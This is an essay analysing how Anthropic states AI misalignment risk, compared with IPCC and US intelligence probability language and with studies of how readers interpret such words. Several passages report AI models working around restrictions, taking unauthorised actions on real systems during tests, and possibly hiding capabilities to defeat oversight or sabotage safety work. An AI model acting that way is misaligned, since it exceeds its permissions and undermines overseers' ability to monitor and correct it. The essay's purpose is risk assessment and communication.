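Anthropic applies the method to three kinds of misalignment. Known misalignment is behavior Anthropic has already seen, such as a model working around restrictions to finish a task. Pervasive misalignment would appear across a wide range of situations, and context-dependent misalignment only in particular ones.

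| Kind of misalignment | Probability that it occurs | Harm if it occurs | Are safeguards likely to prevent the harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High, since Anthropic has observed it | Low | Likely |
| Unknown, severe and pervasive | Very low | No rating | Somewhat likely |
| Unknown, severe and context-dependent | Low when combined with harm | Low when combined with probability | Likely |

The company then adds the three results together and concludes that the covered risk is very low. Nobody can check this step, because the ratings are words and can't be multiplied. If "low" means 5%, two "low" ratings multiply to 0.25%, but if it means 20%, they multiply to 4%, and readers differ widely in what they take "low" to mean. The row for pervasive misalignment relies almost entirely on its first cell. Mowshowitz rejected the last cell in that row, arguing that nobody would have mitigated misalignment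 that had spread widely undetected.

Multiplying the probabilities also works only if each one takes the others into account. Much of the evidence depends on the claim that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to deliberately defeat the oversight Anthropic relies on. Anthropic acknowledges that if this claim is false, many of its other claims fail too. Severe misalignment would then be more likely to exist, and safeguards would be less likely to stop it, so multiplying the two original probabilities as if they were independent would understate the risk.

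A simpler problem with "very low" as an overall rating is that Anthropic rates one part of the risk higher. It rates the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment, such as a hidden flaw that somebody plants during training, as "low". Mowshowitz noticed that the overall rating must therefore be "low" or worse, whatever the company concludes about accidental misalignment, because the total risk can't be smaller than one of its parts.

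### Whether doubt should have raised the rating

Anthropic gave a different reason for the change. Two disclosures had come shortly before publication, and *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) describes both. On 30 July the company reported three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests, because an outside firm's test environment had mistakenly let them reach the internet. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online during one of its own tests. In both cases the testers had deliberately turned off the model's cyber safeguards.

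When Anthropic later released Claude Fable 5.1, it explained that the rating of "low rather than very low" reflected "our increased uncertainty" after these disclosures. But in the August report, as quoted by Mowshowitz, Anthropic had written that its arguments "likely still support" the old rating.

This seems to confuse likelihood with confidence. If Anthropic's estimate had stayed the same and only its trust in the estimate had fallen, the accurate statement would have been "very low, and we are less sure than we were". Discovering that an estimate rests on weaker evidence than assumed is a reason to trust it less, but the discovery doesn't increase the risk itself.

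For very small estimates, however, doubt usually does push the likelihood up, because an estimate close to zero has little room to be too high and a lot of room to be too low. Suppose an argument concludes that the risk is 0.1%. There is a 10% chance that the argument is wrong, and if it is wrong the risk is 5%. The total is then

(0.9 × 0.1%) + (0.1 × 5%) = 0.09% + 0.5% = 0.59%.

That total is nearly six times the argument's own estimate, and about 85% of it comes from the possibility that the argument fails. If the chance of failure doubles to 20%, the total rises to 1.08% with the same argument. Greater uncertainty can therefore justify a higher rating even when the argument still supports "very low". But the 5% risk if the argument fails matters as much as the 10% chance that it fails. If that risk were also only 0.1%, doubting the argument would not change the total.

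Anthropic's case depends heavily on not having seen signs of severe misalignment, which is reassuring only if the company would have seen them. The summer's incidents gave good reason to doubt that it would. Mowshowitz objected that Anthropic had failed to notice its models hacking real websites until similar trouble at OpenAI prompted it to go back through old test runs. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that Anthropic starts by giving severe misalignment a 10% chance and believes it would notice the signs 95% of the time. After seeing no signs, it should lower its estimate to about 0.6%. If it would notice them only 70% of the time, the estimate should be about 3.2%. Learning that it is worse at noticing signs than it believed could therefore raise the company's estimate more than fivefold, even with no new sign that any model has dangerous goals.

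The change was defensible, but Anthropic explained it poorly. According to Mowshowitz, the company called it "an abundance of caution", which suggests that it deliberately set the rating above its best estimate. Anyone who wants to know the likelihood would need that safety margin stated separately. The explanation also leaves unclear whether earlier ratings allowed for the possibility that Anthropic's argument was wrong. If the February rating didn't, part of the apparent increase is only a change of method. Axios' headline about rising risks is fair if the new rating is a likelihood that allows for doubt, rather than the old likelihood with a margin added.

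Elsewhere in the August report, Anthropic did separate its risk rating from its confidence in that rating. It rated automated R&D "low" but added that it was less confident in its assessment of Model 2 than in earlier reports, because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements in the models, as Axios reported.

Mowshowitz agreed that uncertainty alone ruled out "very low". He found the arguments weaker than he had expected, and reading them made him less confident that the risk was low. He said he would be inclined to call it "medium". Because these terms are undefined, readers cannot tell whether he and Anthropic disagree about the risk or only about what to call it.

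### What outside reviewers checked

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has reviewed Anthropic's reports since the pilot. According to Bowman and colleagues, METR and an internal review team both endorsed the "very low" rating in 2025, though both doubted some of the evidence and argument. METR's scoring system allows it to agree with a claim while finding Anthropic's argument for it weak. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, on the February report, grades each claim on whether Anthropic supplied adequate information, whether its reasoning supports the claim, and whether METR agrees. METR may base its agreement on evidence from other sources. It uses "significant issue" for a problem that creates meaningful uncertainty about a claim.

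METR (2026) published its original review of the February section alongside an updated one that anticipated changes to Anthropic's text, and promised another update if the final wording affected its opinions. Readers can therefore compare the two assessments, which is rare in this field. Someone who finds only the newest version of a risk report cannot easily tell which sentences an outsider questioned.

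The reviews of the August report differ greatly in depth. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) covers the part that contains the change from "very low" to "low". The reviewers call it "relatively lightweight" because they relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but made no redactions, and the reviewers state that its feedback did not alter their conclusions. However, people who work only from a company's own account can test its reasoning much better than its facts, and the August change was about facts Anthropic had missed.

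METR had much more information in November, when it reviewed the section on automated R&D with extensive access to non-public data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but METR thought it "plausible that they had crossed their early warning threshold at the time".

### Ratings and thresholds

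The threshold METR meant is a doubling of the pace of AI progress, caused by automation, compared with the time before AI helped with the research. Anthropic regards this as an early warning of a far more extreme danger, in which AI systems improve AI so fast that a single year brings the equivalent of a thousandfold to ten-billionfold increase in scale. The pace of progress could therefore double while the risk from current models stays low.

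OpenAI and Google DeepMind organise their safety frameworks around capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards. Axios reported that OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model in August 2026 because it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities. The public could learn from this something about what the model might be able to do, and that OpenAI would hold it back until it knew more, but not how likely a catastrophe was. That also depends on who has access, because the same model could be very dangerous if anyone could download it and much less so if only a few vetted customers could use it.

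People can test whether a model has reached a threshold, which is an important advantage over ratings such as "low" that have no such test. Anthropic's CoBench benchmark measures how well models diagnose problems that the company's staff have already solved. According to Mowshowitz's account of the August report, Model 2 scored 62.8%, up from 50.3% for Mythos 5, and Anthropic thinks a model able to replace its research staff would score about 85%. An outsider with access could repeat the test and get a different answer.

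Companies can also change their thresholds. In the August report, Anthropic updated its thresholds for automated R&D and new biological weapons. Mowshowitz expects developers to rewrite a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, and he wants them to give something up before they do. Some revisions are improvements, since early definitions were vague. But a statement that a model is below the threshold means little over time unless the company also publishes the old threshold and checks the model against it.

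Thresholds and ratings also differ in how they account for doubt. OpenAI slowed Astra's release because it could not rule out critical capabilities, and it did not have to decide how probable they were. That is a sensible rule for deciding when to be careful, but the warning is worded the same whether the chance is 2% or 60%. With its ratings, Anthropic at least tries to answer what most of the public is asking, which is how likely a catastrophe is.

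### "Low" today and "more than 10%" within a decade

Hubinger holds both views and posted them on the same day. He and Daniel Ziegler reviewed the 2025 pilot internally and endorsed its rating of "very low". His later estimate of more than 10% covered models that do not exist yet.

A developer could truthfully say that the present risk of extinction from AI is low and that the risk over the next decade is higher than 10%. Suppose the annual risk is 0.1% this year, doubles every year until it reaches 2%, and then stays there. The total risk over ten years is about 12%.

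Anthropic's documents give reasons to expect the present rating not to last. In the Opus 4.6 report, the company warned that its argument from experience with earlier models could not establish in advance that all its future models would be adequately safe. That argument needs a recent, similar model that has behaved well, and it weakens as the jump in ability grows. In April, Anthropic wrote that it would have to speed up its work on safeguards "if we are to keep risks low". It also described an "achievable path" to significant improvement, but clarified three days later that this part of the report referred to problems like those found in Mythos Preview, not to all future alignment risks.

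A low rating for present models covers some routes to a future disaster. Anthropic considers whether today's models could corrupt safety research, plant hidden flaws in code or tamper with the data used to train their successors. The rating leaves out the chance that people use honest help from today's models to build a far more capable system next and fail to align it, which is much closer to what Hubinger fears. A company's models could therefore all be accurately rated low until one causes a disaster.

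Anthropic comes closest to rating that future in its discussion of automated R&D, where it lists the possibility of "humanity losing control over civilization entirely". It considers impacts that large "at least plausible" if AI becomes able to do nearly everything people do in key fields of research. This estimate is conditional, and it is vague because "at least plausible" could describe 3% or 70%. Anthropic explained in the same passage that the probabilities are hard to assess and that "we do not have consensus on a specific likelihood". The company has therefore neither adopted nor rejected Hubinger's number. Anthropic could publish the spread of its staff's estimates without settling on one, but in August it reported only that they disagree.

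## How the IPCC states likelihood and confidence, and how AI statements compare

Anthropic gave no likelihood for humanity losing control over civilisation, partly because its staff could not agree on one. Scientists writing IPCC reports often face the same difficulty. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) set common rules for handling it across the panel's three working groups, which cover the physical science of climate change, its effects, and ways to limit it. The Sixth Assessment Report, which began to appear in 2021, used the same note.

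### From evidence to a likelihood term

A team of authors with a finding to publish works through four steps:

1. The team rates the evidence as limited, medium or robust, according to its type, amount, quality and consistency. Several independent lines of good evidence that point the same way count as robust.
2. It rates the agreement on the finding as low, medium or high.
3. It combines the two ratings into a level of confidence: very low, low, medium, high or very high.
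4. If the evidence supports a probability, the team adds a likelihood term or, preferably, the numerical range itself.

The third step has no formula. Confidence rises with both ratings, but two teams could reasonably assign different confidence levels to the same pair of ratings. If the evidence is limited and agreement is low, the team skips the confidence level and publishes only the two ratings. Teams should report low-confidence findings only on matters of major concern, and explain why they are including them.

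The fourth step is the strictest, because authors should have high or very high confidence when they give the probability of an event. They can then leave out the confidence level, so a reader who sees "very likely" alone should assume that confidence is high. The probability may come from statistics, models or a formal survey of experts. Whatever the authors decide, they have to publish a "traceable account" of how they judged the evidence and agreement.

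| Likelihood term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Extremely likely* | 95–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| More likely than not* | Above 50%, up to 100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Extremely unlikely* | 0–5% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

*\*Additional terms from the Fourth Assessment Report that authors may also use.*

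The ranges overlap because every term except "about as likely as not" has a range that extends to either 0% or 100%. "Unlikely" sets an upper limit of 33% and no lower limit, so it correctly describes both a 30% chance and a 0.1% chance, although the first is 300 times the second. Authors may not use "about as likely as not" to mean that they don't know, and have to use the ratings of evidence and agreement instead.

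The Sixth Assessment's finding on climate sensitivity illustrates these steps. Climate sensitivity is how much the Earth's surface would eventually warm if carbon dioxide doubled from its pre-industrial level. *The IPCC Uncertainty Framework*, a philosophical paper on the panel's methods, describes four lines of evidence: scientists' understanding of climate processes, modern temperature records, reconstructions of ancient climates, and relationships between climate models' predictions and present-day observations. Each has weaknesses. Modern records are short, for example, and nobody knows exactly how much warming air pollution has masked. But the lines of evidence support one another. If two independent lines each make a sensitivity below 2°C improbable, together they make it even less probable.

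The IPCC's Sixth Assessment Report gives a best estimate of 3°C for equilibrium climate sensitivity, the long-term warming caused by doubling atmospheric CO2. It states that the true value is "likely" between 2.5 and 4°C and "very likely" between 2 and 5°C, which leaves a probability of at most 10% for values outside 2 to 5°C. The report states only medium confidence in the upper end of the wider range. This departs from the rule that a probability needs high confidence, but readers can see exactly where the exception applies.

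### How authors use the scales

*Confidence levels and likelihood terms in IPCC reports* (Kause, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues, 2022) surveyed experts who were helping to write the Sixth Assessment. It asked what range of probabilities they would attach to "likely" and "very unlikely", each paired with high or medium confidence. For "likely" with high confidence, half of the answers fell within the official range of 66% to 100%. With medium confidence, only 18% did. For "very unlikely", the shares were 42% with high confidence and 20% with medium. The test was strict, since an answer of 60% to 80% for "likely" counted as wrong.

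The experts' estimates of likelihood also changed with the stated confidence level. When it fell from high to medium, they gave wider ranges and moved both ends towards 50%. Many of them evidently took "very unlikely, medium confidence" to describe a more probable event than "very unlikely, high confidence". Anthropic did something similar in August, when it raised its risk rating in response to doubts about its evidence.

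Among physical scientists, 81% followed the note always or very frequently, compared with 53% of social scientists and half of engineers. One respondent wrote that choices, values and behaviour matter a great deal to climate policy and that "we struggle to convey the factors that matter" in the panel's confidence language. Forecasts of AI catastrophe have the same problem, because they depend heavily on what companies and governments choose to do.

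*Uncertainty* (2022), a chapter in a book on the panel edited by Kari De Pryck and Mike Hulme, describes Janzwood's study of three special reports, on 1.5°C of warming, on land, and on the oceans and ice. The study found that report authors were using the official terms more and more. Most of the growth was in confidence levels, which made up 79% of the uncertainty terms in the 1.5°C report's summary for policymakers, and 94% and 98.5% in the other two. Findings of low certainty were fairly common in the chapters but nearly disappeared from the summaries. One author told Janzwood that the team did a "reality check" before proposing a low-confidence finding for the summary, because space is so short. Another said governments may ask why scientists are telling them things they have little confidence in.

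Emphasizing high-confidence findings is reasonable for a report that has hundreds of them. An AI developer has the least confidence in its estimates about loss of control, so if it did the same, it would say too little about the subject the public most needs to hear about.

The panel's language also tends to be cautious. Herrando-Pérez et al. (2019) counted the confidence and likelihood terms in the physical science volume of the Fifth Assessment. On average, confidence was medium and likelihood was no stronger than "likely" or "unlikely". They called this tone "remarkably conservative" and attributed it partly to the panel's own recommendations and partly to political fights over climate science.

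### Whether the two scales fit together

IPCC authors disagree about how confidence and likelihood are related. Wüthrich (2016) identified two interpretations in *Conceptualizing uncertainty*. Some authors think both scales measure how strongly to believe a finding, and that they should use likelihood when they have numbers and confidence when they don't. Others use likelihood to report the result of a particular study or model, and confidence to state whether they trust that result. Most of the authors Janzwood interviewed held the second view.

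In 2015, the risk researchers Aven and Renn objected to the foundations of the IPCC's system. Many statisticians define a probability as a person's degree of belief, which already expresses how sure the person is. On that definition, it is hard to see why the IPCC tells readers not to interpret confidence as a probability. The two-urn example in the first section answers part of this objection. Drawing red was equally likely from both urns, and only the confidence level showed which estimate was more likely to change.

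Casey Helgeson, Richard Bradley and Brian Hill proposed a way to connect the scales and illustrated it with the Fifth Assessment's findings on climate sensitivity. The Fifth Assessment stated with high confidence that the value was likely between 1.5 and 4.5°C, and with medium confidence that it was very unlikely to be above 6°C. The first finding leaves a probability of at most 33% for everything outside its range, so it also implies, with high confidence, that a value above 6°C is unlikely, and the same outcome seems to have two confidence levels.

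Helgeson and his co-authors attach confidence to the range of probabilities, not to the outcome, so they see no contradiction. Scientists can be highly confident that a probability is below 33% and only moderately confident that it is below 10%. To produce such statements, a team would rank possible probability distributions by how plausible it finds them. The most plausible few would give a narrow range with medium confidence, and adding the next few would give a wider range with high confidence.

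*The IPCC Uncertainty Framework* argues that this procedure can't work in practice because, for most climate variables, nobody has a set of distributions that takes account of all the evidence, or a principled way to rank them. The distributions in the literature are mostly based on one or a few lines of evidence each, so none of them represents what any scientist believes overall. In *Navigating confidence–precision trade-offs in assessment*, Bradley, Helgeson and Hill (2025) replied to a comment that apparently makes the same case. They said that their proposal does not depend on any one procedure, that the Sixth Assessment had already used a version of this one, and that trading precision for confidence is legitimate.

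The objection would be even stronger for AI, where the distributions would have to come almost entirely from personal judgement. But a developer can trade precision for confidence without such distributions. For example, it could write, "We have medium confidence that the chance is below 50% and low confidence that it is below 5%." A reader would learn much more from both statements than from either alone.

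### Outcomes that are unlikely and very harmful

If scientists give probabilities only for what they understand well, they can leave out the worst outcomes. The Fourth Assessment Report did not assess how much rapid ice flow from the polar ice sheets might raise sea level, though it noted the omission. *Uncertainty* points out that this matters a lot to anyone building a levee, because one built for the middle of the projected range will be very different from one built for the top.

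In 2010 Mastrandrea and colleagues encouraged IPCC authors to report the extremes of a range, with numbers where possible and a description where not. The Fifth Assessment Report called a collapse of the Atlantic's main system of currents "very unlikely" this century, with high confidence. The Sixth covered the danger of extreme climate sensitivity through the upper end of its range, which it gave with medium confidence. *Uncertainty* says policymakers may now demand information about low-likelihood, high-impact outcomes even while the science is unresolved.

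Scientists still disagree about whether decision-makers should consider poorly understood processes. In *Responses to Community Comments*, a group of researchers told the climate scientist Robert Kopp that they were comfortable including unlikely processes in decision-making if science supported the likelihoods with at least medium confidence. They objected to including processes that nobody understands well enough to make robust projections. Loss of control of future AI would fail their test. Their worry about giving weak ideas too much credence is fair, but a danger can be large even when the evidence for it is weak, and a government that waited for medium confidence might not act until after the event.

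The IPCC is preparing its Seventh Assessment. At a meeting in March 2025, a special report's authors received training in the panel's uncertainty language and in the consistent treatment of risk, according to an IPCC progress report (2025). Governments also considered an expert meeting on high-impact events and tipping points but put off the decision, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Delays and Disagreements*.

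### The American intelligence standard

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Analytic Standards* (2015), better known as Intelligence Community Directive 203, bars American intelligence analysts from stating a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. The IPCC often does this, as in its sentence on the Atlantic currents. Researchers at the National Intelligence University found evidence for the American rule in questions from senior officials who had been confused by sentences containing both.

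The directive also has its own scale of seven ranges, from 1–5% to 95–99%, which overlap only at their endpoints, so some words mean quite different things on the two scales.

| Probability | Terms that fit on the IPCC scale | Term under Directive 203 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | Unlikely, very unlikely, extremely unlikely, exceptionally unlikely | None, because the scale starts at 1% |
| 3% | Unlikely, very unlikely, extremely unlikely | Almost no chance |
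| 15% | Unlikely | Very unlikely |
| 30% | Unlikely | Unlikely |
| 40% | About as likely as not | Unlikely |

Neither scale distinguishes between probabilities below 1%. The IPCC's lowest term, "exceptionally unlikely", covers everything from 1% down to zero, and the intelligence scale has no term below 1%. With eight billion people alive, a 1% chance of extinction amounts to 80 million expected deaths and a one-in-a-million chance to 8,000, yet both are "exceptionally unlikely" on the IPCC scale. Developers who believe that a risk is below 1% should therefore state it in numbers, such as "between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000".

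The two institutions also treat weak evidence differently. An IPCC team that lacks high confidence should usually not give a probability. Intelligence analysts must not avoid "difficult judgments in order to minimize the risk of being wrong". They give a likelihood, explain how weak its basis is, and, where appropriate, identify what evidence would change their minds. This difference makes sense because a president deciding whether to evacuate an embassy can't wait for more research. Public decisions about AI are closer to the president's decision than to a climate assessment that takes years to write.

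### Three AI statements under IPCC rules

An IPCC team would first ask for the event, period and assumptions, which most AI statements leave out. Even with those, it would rate the evidence about catastrophe from future AI as limited, because such a catastrophe has never happened and no accepted theory predicts one. It would rate agreement as low, because Hinton and LeCun are both eminent in the field and hold nearly opposite views. Under a strict reading of the guidance note, the team would publish only those two ratings. In practice, most IPCC authors would probably add "low confidence". In Kause and colleagues' survey, only 12% of the experts declined to give a confidence level when evidence and agreement were both low, although under the note all of them should have declined. The team would not use a likelihood term in either case.

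**Amodei's 25%.** Going by the numbers alone, a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly" is "unlikely", and a 75% chance that they go "really, really well" is "likely". Amodei's statement would become:

> It is unlikely that AI will turn out very badly, and likely that it will turn out very well.

The IPCC's official terms make a one-in-four chance of disaster sound reassuring. Amodei followed one of the panel's recommendations, probably without knowing it, by giving the chances of both the good and the bad outcome. Mastrandrea and colleagues suggest this because people react differently to a 10% chance of dying and a 90% chance of surviving.

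Under a strict reading, the event is too ambiguous for even a confidence level, and the authors would have to describe what the outcome depends on:

> Advanced AI could lead to great benefits or to a catastrophe (limited evidence, low agreement). The outcome depends on how fast AI improves, whether developers can make it act as people intend, and how governments respond.

This version reflects the evidence more accurately, but readers could not tell from it that the head of a leading AI company thinks disaster is a serious possibility.

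**Hubinger's "more than 10% within the next decade".** No term on the IPCC scale fits this estimate. It covers everything from just above 10% to 100%, while the panel's terms for improbable events all start at zero and so can't express "at least". The closest translation is a double negative:

> It is not very unlikely that AI will kill all humans by September 2036.

If Hubinger had added an upper limit of 30%, his estimate would fit under "unlikely". But the word would drop his lower limit, which was the point of the post. The strict version has no likelihood at all:

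> AI could cause human extinction by September 2036 (limited evidence, low agreement).

That is close to Coxon's original warning with an added label about the evidence, and it gives readers no better idea of how large the chance is.

An intelligence analyst who shared Hubinger's view, and who put the chance between 10% and 20%, would write two sentences:

> It is very unlikely (10–20%) that AI will cause human extinction by September 2036. We have low confidence in this judgement because it concerns systems that do not yet exist.

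Giving the number with "very unlikely" keeps the phrase from sounding reassuring. On this evidence, the intelligence format suits AI statements better than the strict IPCC format, provided the number always accompanies the word.

The IPCC note's method of rating a cause and its effect separately works better for claims about future systems. Christiano expects people to lose control permanently if they build superintelligence without more robust alignment. A developer could state its confidence in that conditional claim, and separately its confidence that somebody will build such a system by 2036. People who disagree about when that will happen might find that they agree on the conditional claim.

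The IPCC uses "low" to describe confidence or agreement, never likelihood, so an IPCC author who saw "low" beside a finding would take it as a warning that the finding is poorly supported. Anthropic uses "low" for a risk it considers small. Its August method also combines the probability of harm with the amount of harm, whereas the IPCC's likelihood terms cover only probability.

Anthropic's evidence is much better here than for either personal estimate, because people can test and monitor a model that already exists. Its 186-page report also resembles the traceable account that the IPCC requires. A team might rate the evidence as medium, and agreement as medium too, since METR endorsed the first rating in 2025 while Mowshowitz would call the August risk "medium". If Anthropic's staff put the probability below 1%, the statement could read:

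> It is exceptionally unlikely that sabotage by the models assessed in August 2026 will make a global catastrophe much more likely (medium confidence).

Anthropic would be openly bending the rule about high confidence, as the Sixth Assessment Report did for climate sensitivity. But the 1% figure is invented, because Anthropic has attached no range to its rating. "Unlikely", which allows up to 33%, is just as faithful a translation. Anthropic could resolve the ambiguity by publishing one number.

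### What developers cannot borrow

A developer could adopt some of the panel's working practices with very little effort. Mastrandrea and colleagues warn that groups tend to converge on one view and become overconfident in it, and that authors anchor too much on earlier estimates. They suggest that each author write down a personal assessment before the group discussion. Anthropic rated the sabotage risk "very low" in three consecutive assessments. If each reviewer wrote down an estimate before seeing the previous rating, it would help show whether the rating stayed the same because of the evidence or because reviewers anchored on the earlier one.

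The conditions that give IPCC terms their authority are much harder to reproduce. IPCC assessments draw on a large published literature that other scientists can check, while much of a developer's evidence comes from its own tests on its own models. The IPCC (2026) also invited experts worldwide to comment on the first draft of its new physical science report between 10 August and 2 October, the first of several rounds of review. By contrast, the METR researchers who reviewed Anthropic's August section on misalignment worked from the company's own account, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication.

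Governments then approve each IPCC summary sentence by sentence. In 2021 Saudi Arabia's delegate objected to the word "unequivocally" in a statement about human influence on the climate, and accepted the sentence only after a compromise on the wording around it. Germany's delegate wanted stronger wording, and asked why the authors called it "virtually certain" that land would go on warming more than the ocean instead of stating it as a fact. The authors explained that natural variation could hide the difference for a while. *Uncertainty* argues that delegates sometimes use such questions cynically, to stall a report or weaken it, and authors leave out some contentious findings in advance. An AI developer doesn't face this obstruction, but it also doesn't have to defend each word to people with different interests before publication.

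"Agreement" also means less inside one company. When the IPCC rates agreement as high, it is describing agreement among researchers at many institutions, often using different methods. Ten employees who have read the same internal documents, and may own shares in the company, could agree completely and still provide little more evidence than one of them. A developer that uses the IPCC's terms should say who agreed and whether any of them work outside the company.

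## Experiments on what people understand by probability words

In March 1951 the US government's Office of National Estimates, which wrote forecasts for senior officials, judged that a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia that year "should be considered a serious possibility". Sherman Kent recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* that a few days later the chairman of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff asked him what odds the phrase stood for. Kent answered that he had been thinking of about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This startled the chairman, who, like his staff, had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds.

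Kent then asked his Board colleagues who had approved the wording what odds they had in mind. Each gave different odds, ranging from 20–80 to 80–20. This was the office's twenty-ninth estimate, and Kent wondered whether the Board had spent five months agreeing on sentences without agreeing on what they meant.

Kent and a colleague, Max Foster, drew up a table that assigned numbers to probability phrases. They started with 11 phrases, decided that the distinctions were finer than their evidence could support, and cut the list to five. "Probable" meant 75%, give or take about 12 points, and "almost certainly not" meant 7%, give or take about 5. They also ruled that analysts must never put an adjective in front of "possible", because Kent wanted to keep the bare word for important events whose odds nobody could estimate. "Serious possibility" broke this rule because the adjective hinted at odds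 without giving any.

Some colleagues, whom Kent called the "poets", thought the table gave language a bogus precision. They also argued that many readers were poets too, and would miss the intended meaning however carefully the analyst wrote. Kent admitted this was true and said he deplored it. *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, a survey by his colleague David Wark, found general agreement on what "probable" meant and much disagreement about most other expressions.

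### How the public reads IPCC sentences

The IPCC's table of likelihood terms defines each term, so psychologists can compare what readers understand with what the IPCC meant. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, recruited 223 volunteers around the University of Illinois and showed them 13 sentences taken or adapted from the IPCC's 2007 report. For each sentence, the volunteers gave their best estimate of the probability the authors intended, and the lowest and highest values they thought consistent with the sentence.

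The volunteers were in four groups. The first saw only the words, and the second could also open the IPCC's table by clicking a button. The third saw the official range beside each word, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)", which is called the verbal-numerical format. The fourth saw a narrower range within the official one.

| Term | Official range | Median estimate without numbers in the sentence | Median estimate with numbers in the sentence |
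|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | Above 90% | 86% | 90% |
| Likely | Above 66% | 67% | 70% |
| Unlikely | Below 33% | 33% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | Below 10% | 33% | 17% |

People took the words to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the official ranges, especially at the low end. When the sentence gave no numbers, "unlikely" and "very unlikely" had the same median estimate. A quarter of the volunteers thought "very likely" meant less than 70%. The separate table helped only a little, raising the share of people whose whole interval for "very unlikely" lay inside the official range from 5% to 8%.

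Three of the six sentences that used "unlikely" or "very unlikely" were hard to follow because they contained a double negative, such as that heat waves are very unlikely *not* to become more frequent. Anyone who missed the second negative would have given far too high a number. But the researchers found no systematic differences between sentences that used the same term, so this confusion probably explains little of the result.

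In a much larger 2014 study, almost 11,000 people in 25 samples and 17 languages judged eight IPCC sentences (summarised in Budescu, 2016, *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports*). One group had the separate table, and the other saw the numerical range beside every probability word. Answers matched the official meanings 27% of the time in the first group and 40% in the second. The gain was largest for the extreme terms, from 16% to 32% for "very unlikely" and from 19% to 37% for "very likely". The tendency to answer closer to 50% appeared in every sample.

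A gain of 13 percentage points is large for a few extra characters, but most answers still fell outside the ranges people had just read. Budescu told Verma, Howgego and Padma, reporting for SciDev.Net, that some people may be unable to set aside their own views about the event, even when asked only what the authors meant. If so, people would be especially likely to misinterpret a company's figure for the risk of AI catastrophe, because many already have strong opinions on the subject.

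N. H. Ravindranath, an IPCC author, told the same reporters that he saw no reason to change the format. He said that policymakers from 195 countries had understood the existing terms and that none had "raised any serious objection". The lack of objections is weak evidence that they understood. Kent's Board had not objected to "serious possibility" either, and people who misread a word usually don't realize it.

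Another weakness of separate definitions is that many people don't look at them. *Communicating uncertainty using words and numbers*, a review of this research by Dhami and Mandel, reports that only about half of participants used a guideline table or a pop-up translation when one was available. If Anthropic defined "very low" once in a 186-page report, few people who read the phrase in a news story would see the definition.

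Illinois volunteers shown the narrower ranges kept their intervals inside the official limits 39% of the time, compared with 22% for those shown the full official ranges. Part of that gain is automatic, since a narrower range leaves room for error before an interval crosses the official limits, but readers clearly noticed the extra precision. The volunteers also gave "likely" a higher number in a sentence about "the most extreme hot nights" than in one about a 4-metre rise in sea level. The researchers suspected that the vagueness of the first event affected how people read the probability, and advised authors to define events precisely. On that view, "things go really, really badly" is too vague an event to use, even with an exact percentage.

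Budescu also proposed changing the official ranges to match ordinary usage. When he and his colleagues based the ranges on what Americans said the words meant, about 40% of British and Australian answers fell inside them, compared with 26% for the IPCC's ranges. Changing the ranges this way would not help much with rare disasters. Dhami and Mandel report that people interpret words meant to convey chances below 10% as meaning much higher chances, so ranges based on ordinary usage could not distinguish 1% from 0.01%.

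### "A small chance" and "unlikely"

Two phrases can convey the same probability but leave opposite impressions. "There is a small chance of a flood" makes people think about how the flood could happen, while "a flood is unlikely" makes them think about why it won't. Psychologists call this directionality. *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science* (Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues, 2025) reports eight experiments on it with 4,150 people.

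In the first experiment, 301 UK residents each saw climate forecasts that used one of four probability phrases. They estimated the probability and then finished a sentence such as "It is unlikely that the area will be flooded, because…" with a reason for or against a flood. They also judged whether a scientist who used the phrase in a round-table discussion was agreeing or disagreeing with colleagues.

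| Phrase | Average estimate | Chose a reason against the flood | Thought the scientist disagreed with colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is unlikely | 19% | 91% | 53% |
| The likelihood is low | 18% | 86% | 35% |
| There is a small probability | 15% | 43% | 26% |
| There is a small possibility | 15% | 21% | 22% |

The differences between the four estimates were not statistically significant, but the reasons differed greatly. The phrase most relevant to AI developers, "the likelihood is low", contains no negative word, yet most people treated it almost exactly like "unlikely". Further experiments found a similar contrast between "the chance is small" and "a small chance", so changing the word order can reverse a phrase's direction.

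The way people use "unlikely" in conversation may explain this. They tend to say it when they doubt something they have just heard, according to the University of Essex's *Public trust in science undermined by UN risk language* (2025). In an earlier experiment that Juanchich and her co-authors describe, people more often called a 30% probability "unlikely" after someone had said 50%, and "a chance" after someone had said 10%. A company that responds to a frightening headline with "the risk is low" may therefore seem to dispute the headline even if it agrees with it.

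"Unlikely" also suggested that there was little evidence for the outcome. In the second experiment, people looked at a graph of how many climate models predicted each amount of sea-level rise, and chose a value to complete a forecast. When the forecast used "unlikely", 60% chose a rise that no model had predicted, compared with 11% when it used "there is a small possibility". Most of these people had read the graph correctly.

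The size of the effect depends on the topic. In newspaper-style headlines about rising temperatures, people's estimates of scientific agreement differed by more than one standard deviation between the two wordings, but in headlines about declining rainfall the gap was only about a fifth of one. The direction of the wording didn't always change how worried people were. In an experiment with 802 people, "unlikely" and "a small probability" left people about equally concerned about 3°C of warming. A printed range of 10–33% directed attention towards the event, as "a small probability" did.

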